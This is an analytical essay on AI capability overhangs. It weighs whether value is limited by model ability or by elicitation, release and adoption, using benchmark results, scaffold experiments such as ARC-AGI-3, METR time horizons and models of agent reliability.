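# Will AI Be Limited by What Models Can Do or by How They Are Used? Capability Limits, Unused Potential and Policy Planning

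## What it means for AI to be capability-limited or to have unused potential

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models could do if people used them well and what people use them for. AI is capability-limited where better models would add much more value than better use of existing ones. People use both ideas to explain why AI systems get very high scores on tests while most people and firms make modest use of them.

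OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) illustrates unused potential. It reports that frontier models could complete about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, at the level of industry experts. It also reports that 14% of the active, paying users of ChatGPT's corporate version had never tried its reasoning features.

One possible explanation is that models still lack abilities that real jobs require and tests leave out. Another is that models have the abilities, but people have trouble drawing them out, releasing them, adopting them or turning them into output. Planners who believe the first explanation should watch the next models, while those who believe the second should watch offices, hospitals and ministries, where a great deal could change even if no new model came out.

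A benchmark, such as GDPval, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR, an independent research organisation, records how long skilled people take over each task in a set, then calculates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time (or 80% of the time, for a stricter measure). The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, so researchers can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. All of these measure what a model can do under test conditions, not how much work people give it.

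### If progress stopped today

If frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, never improved again, how much value could people still add by using them better? This question separates limited capability from unused potential better than any test score does.

Several writers have recently argued that AI could have large effects even if its abilities stopped improving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, thinks that AI frozen at its present abilities would still be "Internet big". Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep finding uses for present models if work on stronger ones halted, and thinks those uses could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two leading models of September 2026, are already capable enough to transform large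 parts of the economy and can do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

In Mollick's examples, Astra turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game, and Fable reconstructed Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and two catalogues. Fable identified some 5,000 books and placed them among 27,000 shelf slots. These examples are good evidence that the models can do far more than most users ask of them, but poor evidence of how much the economy would gain if users asked for more, because there was no existing demand for either product and the person giving the instructions was unusually good at it.

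A little notation keeps the argument straight. Write the value that an economy gets from AI in a year as V(C, A), where C is the capability of the models and A is the ability to absorb them: the skills, data, software, permissions and reorganised work that let people put a model to use. Let C₀ and A₀ be today's levels, C₁ the capability of the next generation of models, and A* the best absorption that anyone could realistically reach with today's models. The overhang, in units of value, is

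V(C₀, A*) − V(C₀, A₀)

and the gain from dropping better models into today's organisations is

V(C₁, A₀) − V(C₀, A₀).

An economy, sector or firm is capability-limited when it would gain much more from better models than from better use of existing ones. When better use would bring much more, the main issue is the overhang, or unused potential. The two gains can also be about equal.

The effect of raising C or A depends on how they combine. Suppose extra capability is useless without matching absorption, and vice versa, so that V = min(C, A). If C is 64 and A is 4, value is 4, and doubling absorption doubles value while doubling capability does nothing. If instead V = C × A, doubling either one doubles value from any starting point, so the remaining question is which is easier to double. People who argue over "the" bottleneck tacitly assume something close to the min version. Real work probably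 lies somewhere between the two, and because C and A have no natural units, a chart is unlikely to show which one limits value.

Mollick's phrase about proper guidance raises a further problem. A model that needs an expert to brief it and check its work is hard to absorb. This could be called a shortage of A, because few firms have such experts, or a shortage of C, because a better model would need less supervision. Training staff would help, and so would improving the model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, have disagreed over roughly this question.

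### Four places where ability goes unused

If no amount of prompting, tooling or patience will get a model to do something, the model lacks the ability, and only a better model will be able to do it. Every other obstacle to turning potential into output arises at some stage between the model and its use in the economy.

The path starts with elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has through better prompts, tools, further training or more inference compute (the computing power used to run a model rather than train it). Much of this work goes into the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. Mowshowitz calls the process "unhobbling" and thinks plenty of it remains to be done with existing models.

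An ability that a developer has elicited may still stay inside the company because of safety concerns, a shortage of computing power, or the lack of a product built around it. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans quotes OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo, on researchers who message her to announce "something pretty cool" and ask how she is going to use it in chat. Before release, developers may use such a model for their own work, which is called internal deployment. Release can also be partial, because the strongest models cost the most to run. Evans interprets OpenAI's move into advertising as partly a way to fund access to them for people who do not pay.

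Adoption comes after release. Economists use "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households, and "adoption lag" for the time between a capability becoming available and people using it routinely. Mowshowitz is complaining about adoption when he says that most people have used only ChatGPT, for trivial tasks, and have never heard of the agents that write software.

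Even daily use of AI may not raise output. OpenAI describes a Dutch general practitioner, Fleurique Franke, who has ChatGPT draft replies to patients, reviews them herself, and by the company's account saves about a third of her time. Output rises if she uses that time for more consultations, but not if she works shorter days, though she would still be better off. OpenAI says that her two clinics, which serve roughly 4,300 patients, are expanding capacity, but does not say by how much. Firms face the same problem on a larger scale, because a new technology often yields returns only after complementary investment in training, data, software and reorganisation. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reports that the finance chiefs whom Friar met at Davos in January were already convinced about AI, but that return on investment, clean data and the need for simpler systems were holding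 up deployment.

Losses along this path multiply. If developers have elicited 80% of the useful ability in their models and released 90% of that, firms have adopted 40% of what was released, and half of the adopted use affects output, then the share of useful ability that affects output is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 14%. Releasing everything they elicited would raise that share only to 16%, while doubling adoption would raise it to 29%. These figures are invented, but they show why knowing that an overhang exists is not much help without knowing which stage it occurs at.

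### Both at once, and one after the other

The same error rate can make AI capability-limited in one trade and leave it with a large overhang in another, because mistakes matter more in some work than in other work. In a 2020 online discussion of whether language models might one day drive cars, a commenter observed that driving is very unforgiving of mistakes, whereas anyone can fix a bad paragraph. The same difference can exist within one firm, if the marketing department can work with a flawed first draft but the people who sign off safety certificates cannot.

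The conditions can also follow one another. A trade may wait years for a model that is reliable enough, and during that time training staff to use AI achieves little. When such a model is released, the trade has an overhang, because the model can do the work but nobody has reorganised around it. Some years later, firms have caught up and are waiting for better models again. If progress at the frontier slowed, firms would catch up faster, at least in relative terms. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that a slowdown would suit the leading AI companies, whether or not they are sincere in calling for one, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that their own progress has caused.

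### How fast the gap can grow

Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months and absorption every 12, and that both start at 1. After two years capability has doubled six times and stands at 64. Absorption has doubled twice and stands at 4. Capability is then 16 times absorption. After t months the ratio is

2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/12) = 2^(t/6)

so the gap itself doubles every six months, and would be 64-fold after three years.

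These rates are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The 12 months for absorption is a guess. In January 2026 OpenAI was citing METR's estimate that the length of task AI could perform doubled roughly every seven months. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, the gap after two years is less than threefold. Progress may have sped up since then. Daily Maverick's opinion piece *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous rate, though on incomplete evidence from a single company. Task length is also different from value, since a model that handles tasks twice as long may be worth much more than twice as much to one firm and nothing extra to another.

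The gap can grow even if nobody falls further behind. Say that ordinary use always trails the frontier by exactly 12 months, and that capability doubles every 4. The frontier is then always eight times ahead. If the best models can handle 8-hour tasks, ordinary users give them 1-hour tasks, and the difference is 7 hours. A year later the best models handle 64-hour tasks, ordinary use has reached 8 hours, and the difference is 56. Firms are adopting exactly as promptly as before. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of d, the difference is

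C(t) − C(t − L) = C(t) × (1 − 2^(−L/d))

which is a fixed fraction of something that keeps growing. If progress speeds up, so that d shrinks, the ratio widens as well. This is worth remembering whenever someone cites a widening overhang as proof that firms are dragging their feet. It might be, but steady adoption behind a fast-moving frontier would look the same.

### Where the word comes from

The term "overhang" predates the argument about adoption and first referred to hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that lists a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as a reference, defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. AI projects of the time, such as chess programs and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, used up the available computing power by searching deeper or running more operations in parallel.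 This brute-force approach was unlikely to be the best use of the hardware, so a better algorithm might cause a jump in capability without better computers.

Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, applied the idea to companies' ability and willingness to spend rather than to algorithms. Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't because nobody realised it was possible. OpenAI had just published GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $5 million in computing power and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so they could easily afford a model 100 times larger, at $1 billion or more. Jones considered possible obstacles, including too little training data, too few chips and the difficulty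 of networking hundreds of thousands of processors, and judged that several could cause delays of more than a few months but that none would clearly prevent such a model from being built.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a LessWrong post, reports that researchers were using several definitions of “compute overhang” and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked what it meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware. The post proposed a narrower definition, in which there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. It still recommended avoiding the term or defining it every time.

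Business leaders then began using the word in a different sense. In December 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of a "model overhang", in which "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" (Chopra, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Nadella expected attention to shift in 2026 from single models to systems that coordinate several models and agents. On this view, much of what is missing is engineering around the model.

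In the older uses, the surplus is computing power or money, and what is missing is a more capable model that somebody could build. In Nadella's use, the capable model already exists. The difference matters for anyone considering a pause in AI development, because "a pause affects the overhang" could mean that the overhang grows or that it shrinks. If developers stopped large training runs while chips kept getting cheaper, a compute overhang would build up, and the eventual restart could bring a sudden jump in capability. The same pause would give firms time to catch up with existing models, so a capability overhang would tend to shrink.

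### OpenAI's definition, and Evans's objection

OpenAI made capability overhang a theme of its public policy work in January 2026, and defined it in two ways that do not quite match. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines it as "the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using ...". *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. If all of a firm's staff used the most advanced features every day but its output did not change, the firm would have closed the gap in use without narrowing the gap in value. OpenAI's measurements concern use, and mostly compare heavy users with typical ones. The company concedes that this is an imperfect substitute for comparing typical use with the true limits of the models.

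OpenAI attributes the overhang to a lack of access and of "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to put AI to serious use. Its remedies include training schemes, certificates and partnerships with governments, many of which involve more people using OpenAI's products. The historical argument for these remedies is reasonable. OpenAI says the biggest gains from steam engines and semiconductors came from everyday use at scale, not from invention alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have no product to sell here and reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, also class AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

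Still, the companies that say users are the bottleneck also sell the models. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* presents Simo's and Nadella's versions of the claim as the industry's story for the year. Evans writes that talk of a capability gap seems to him "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (a product that enough people want to keep using). When he wrote, ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day. Evans doubts that a better model will help people who cannot think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, though he allows that it might. He thinks it at least equally likely that they are stuck in front of a blank screen, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for their needs, however good the model.

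Evans's objection contains two different claims. If the chatbot is the wrong product, the overhang still exists, but the remedy is better software, and courses in prompting will not do much. If people simply have little that they want a model to do, then V is nearly flat in both directions, so neither a better model nor better user training would add much, and people lose little by leaving the potential unused. We cannot tell from his figures which claim is right. The figures also cover all ChatGPT users, most of whom are on the free version, so they are weak evidence of what a bank or a software company could do with the same models.

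## Abilities that ordinary testing and use do not bring out

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers used to turn one piece of text into another. The results depend on the input text, how long the model runs, and what other software does with the output. The same model can therefore score very differently on the same test, and someone who types a short question into a chat window may see much less than the model can do.

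The simplest remedy is a better prompt. A few solved examples, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise scores without extra training, and anyone with access to the model can try this. Sometimes asking the right question is enough. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, then proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces, so nobody had to build anything to get the proof. However, knowing that a problem has a solution is a considerable hint.

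A scaffold takes more work to build. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a command, such as code to run. The scaffold runs the code, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It also controls what to keep when the text gets too long, whether another copy of the model checks the work, and when to stop. Outside programmers can build scaffolds as well as the model's developers can, if they can pay for the model calls. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it freely.

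Further training changes a model's weights. Developers can fine-tune a model on a small set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning produced the "reasoning models" that write out a long series of steps before they answer. Outsiders can train a model further only if it is open-weight or the developer gives permission.

The last method is to use more inference compute, by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. This takes money but not much skill, and it can make up for a model's smaller size. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

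These gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. In *Thomson* (2026), combining four runs on each question raised the average score of Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, by 6.1 points to 71.2. After further training, a single run scored 71.9 at about a quarter of the running cost, and combining four runs added only 2.0 points. The developer pays for the training once, but someone has to pay for the extra runs on every question.

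### Measuring the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such methods in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with computing power C and measure its score with the new method. Then estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the method would reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

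C′ ÷ C

so a gain of 5 means that the method helps as much as five times the training compute would. The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computing power that trained GPT-4. For a model of that size, a gain of 5 would match $250 million of training. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, which would be less than $500,000.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
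|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| An agent scaffold with memory and a chance to correct mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
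| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues used published scores rather than running their own experiments. They could often establish only that an improved model had beaten some larger one, so many of their figures are minimums, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, training a model on examples of people following instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

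The result also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes this point about training algorithms, and treats the gain from an algorithm as a function of compute instead of a single number. A method that helps large models more than small ones can seem to improve over the years only because models have grown.

The most important update to the measure came from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve of test scores against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much. The central estimate across several tests and models was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's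 models, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning during use.

Epoch calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The size of the gain depends on how long the reasoning models run on each question, and the calculation leaves out other improvements in algorithms. Epoch also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Very large gains are hard to interpret because they correspond to training runs that would need more data than exists. More recent work tends to report the points gained from a stated budget instead.

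The best such measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about the same amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

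Scores on software tests also rose little, but the usual budgets for those tests were already large. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The two oldest models in the main comparison, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving on FrontierMath earlier than newer ones. Testing with a fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

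### A scaffold that threw away the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material to save space, instead of dropping messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

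ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has since got a similar result with GPT-6 Astra on games that it does not publish, which matters because OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, on the standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. On a scaffold that preserves reasoning and uses compaction, Astra reached 99.9% for $18,817, and it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". In this case, a lot of extra reasoning did not make up for the lost memory.

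The new model mattered as well. On the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the gains from a better model and a better scaffold. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

It is debatable whether the missing 37 points count as unused ability. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games on the standard scaffold, so it counts deciding what to write down as part of the skill. The higher figure is more useful to a company that wants to know what Astra will do in a product, because products can preserve the reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

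Few scaffolds make this much difference. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) compared 64 pairs of results, each from the same model in two scaffolds, and found a median gap of 16 points. But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Don't Blame the Model* (2026) summarises an experiment that held the model fixed across 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold and found no upward trend in the share of tasks solved. The test computer can also affect the score. When Anthropic gave the same model and scaffold more computing resources, success rates rose, mainly because fewer runs crashed.

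Plausibly, a scaffold greatly affects performance when it lacks something the model needs, while competent general-purpose scaffolds differ mostly in cost.

### What more spending finds in mathematics

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician shows what an elaborate scaffold can add to a model, in this case Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent coordinates the project and starts several lines of work, others search the literature or write code, and reviewer agents reject work that fails their checks. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%. The comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the base model had a token limit and the co-mathematician had none.

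Expert users can get still more out of the system. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave it an open question in group theory, and it produced a proof that one of its own reviewers marked as wrong. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof. This would not have counted as a success in either of the two benchmark scores.

Results on the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark give one estimate of what such discoveries cost. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A solution counts only if the model writes it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, with one attempt and $300 per problem, Astra solved two and four other models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about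 $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, from 1931, at a cost of $405. They did not count it because the budget was accidentally too large. With a $500 limit, the official score would have been three.

Epoch then made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five problems in all, at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. It solved two of the five every time it tried them, sometimes for under $200. It also completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in total, without solving any of them. In these set-ups, most of the problems were probably well beyond what this model could solve with slightly more spending.

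Other people have since done better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. We don't know how many attempts or how much computing power that release took, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from spending. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same complaint about such announcements in general, because companies publish their successes and rarely their failures.

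### Why elicitation gives only a lower bound

Write s(M, e) for the score that model M gets with elicitation method e. The model's full ability on a test is the highest value of s(M, e) over every possible method, but testers can only try some of them:

best score found ≤ best score possible

New testing methods can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, but no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, while one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with the wrong prompt, too small a budget or a scaffold that deleted its memory. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their limits are unknown.

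The format of a test can also hide ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. In Epoch's benchmark, a model could find a good argument but run out of money while formalising it.

However, the lower bound holds only if the marking is accurate. Lean makes false successes very unlikely. The co-mathematician's reviewer agents are less dependable. When an agent cannot fix a flawed argument, repeated review sometimes leads to a version whose flaw the reviewers can no longer detect. Counting such arguments as correct would overstate what the model can do.

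Goemans and colleagues discuss gains that a developer cannot measure before release because they depend on things it lacks, such as classified data or specialised hardware. They note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. This question can be answered, at least in principle, and it helps regulators write testing rules and developers set safety margins more than a search for the absolute limit does.

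### Are developers racing past their own models?

In an online exchange when GPT-5 was a leading model, a researcher who had studied open-source models argued that AI companies were leaving a growing amount of their models' ability undiscovered. Most of what GPT-3 could do was unknown when OpenAI released it, and people found out by prompting it, building scaffolds and studying it for years. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone does this work. People also tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist, so by the time a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the model may be far beyond it.

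Some respondents accepted that an overhang existed but doubted that it was growing. They argued that since GPT-4, reinforcement learning had brought out most of the easily reached abilities, at least on tasks like those in training. They thought that spending vast amounts on inference might bring forward the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but would cost too much to be practical. Another participant pointed out that METR had put a lot of effort into scaffolds for its own tests and had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better models.

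Critics also asked for an example of something useful that current models were failing to do but could do with better elicitation. The researcher answered that in three years people would know many more uses for these models, even if nobody could name them yet, just as people had learned to do much more with models over the previous three years. This is a fair answer, but it makes the claim hard to test. A better test, raised in the same discussion, is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if they were given the best possible elicitation.

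Later results suggest that models can sometimes do more than ordinary testing and use bring out. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 public games, and Sol reproduced one of Astra's mathematical results when someone asked it to. These are good examples of what the critics wanted to see, and they took little effort to produce.

On harder tasks, the evidence favours the sceptics. Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős problems on Epoch's budget. Even with its memory restored, it scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, while Astra scored 62.7% on the scaffold without that help, though on a different set of games. Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test on another set of open conjectures, in which neither a more advanced agent nor a library of mathematics papers improved on a basic set-up.

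The estimate of 6 to 12 months remains untested, because these results are measured in points and dollars, not months. The evidence does suggest that the overhang is uneven. It is small in coding, where developers have trained models intensively and testers already allow large budgets, and larger where long search improves results or a standard test leaves out something the model needs.

### Tasks that are hard to check

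A computer can check whether an answer is right in mathematics, programming and puzzle games, but not in most office work. Reinforcement learning needs such a check to reward success. Repeated attempts need one too, because fifty answers are of little use to someone who cannot pick out the good one.

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points to their scores when the software told them whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the second figure overstates the practical gain, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a doctor who received only the last answer would have seen little of the benefit.

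Epoch's study of reasoning models found a similar pattern. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and two of the weakest cases were writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken, though reasoning models did well on one test of open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to mark, so an average over them probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

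Models may also have the most unused ability in messy work, because developers have spent much less effort on it. After Claude ran a small shop and made many mistakes, Anthropic thought that more careful prompts and better business tools could fix a large share of them. One participant in the online exchange suggested assuming that, with better elicitation, models could do as well on messy tasks as they already do on the tasks developers train them for. He meant this as a cautious assumption for judging danger, but it would be an optimistic one for forecasting productivity.

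## Abilities that test scores suggest but real work shows missing

A model can score well on tests of a skill and still be of little use in a job that needs it. In a job, the model has to give a long series of good answers, often without clear instructions, rather than the single one that tests usually require.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a task step by step with little supervision, gets each step right 99% of the time. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would hardly show this improvement, even though it makes the agent much more reliable on long tasks.

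This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If it caught and fixed half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and it would finish about 61% of tasks. A scaffold can provide some of this checking, so poor reliability is not always a limit of the model.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills for any single step. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord then proposed a simple model of METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

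2^(−t/H)

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Horizons would need to double about six times before an agent could do 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability. That would take nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time in Ord's data, or about two years if horizons doubled every four months.

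### What METR has measured

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, these were "at least 16 hours" and 3 hours 6 minutes. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% figure as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Both 80% figures are shorter than the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts, so Mythos Preview failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

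These estimates are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR puts the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks and that people have often guessed how long those take a human instead of measuring it.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

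Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on work with checkable answers therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week's work in any office job.

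### Do agents fail at random?

The shape of the success curve matters a great deal for planning, because many uses need far more than 50% reliability. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the chance of failure change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

2^(−(t/H)^k)

This model is the same as Ord's if k is 1. If k is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and found no sign that k was closer to the human value in bigger models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this model was probably better than his own.

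The change raises predicted success on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k = 0.6, the 80% horizon falls to about 2.4 hours and the 99% horizon to about 50 seconds. However, METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", though much useful work requires 99% reliability.

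An agent's overall failure rate may also fall over time even if its failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. Its overall failure rate would be 27.5% in the first hour but only about 7% in the sixth, because most of the tasks still in progress by then would be the easier ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, even with unlimited data. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information, so Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure becomes less likely during a task. For five frontier models in METR's older data, there was some evidence that it becomes more likely, as it would if errors compounded. But this depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified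 from the data, such as that difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a given METR task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Models were therefore often consistently good or bad at a particular task, which is more useful for a manager to know than the exact curve.

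If an agent's failures were random, a firm could reduce them by running the agent again and picking the good result, provided it could recognise one. If the same tasks fail every time, repetition helps little and the firm needs a better model or a different method. It can still use the present model for the tasks that succeed every time, once it knows which those are. Some apparent unreliability may therefore come from firms not knowing where a model already works, which is a form of overhang. However, office tasks vary more than repeated runs of one test, so finding the dependable ones would be harder than METR's data suggests.

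### Reliability and accuracy

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and co-authors argued in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) that researchers should measure reliability separately from accuracy. Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent gets right on average. Reliability, as they use the term, covers whether the agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes to its instructions or tools, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm they do. If two agents are both 90% accurate, one that always fails at the same kind of task is much easier to work with than one that fails at random.

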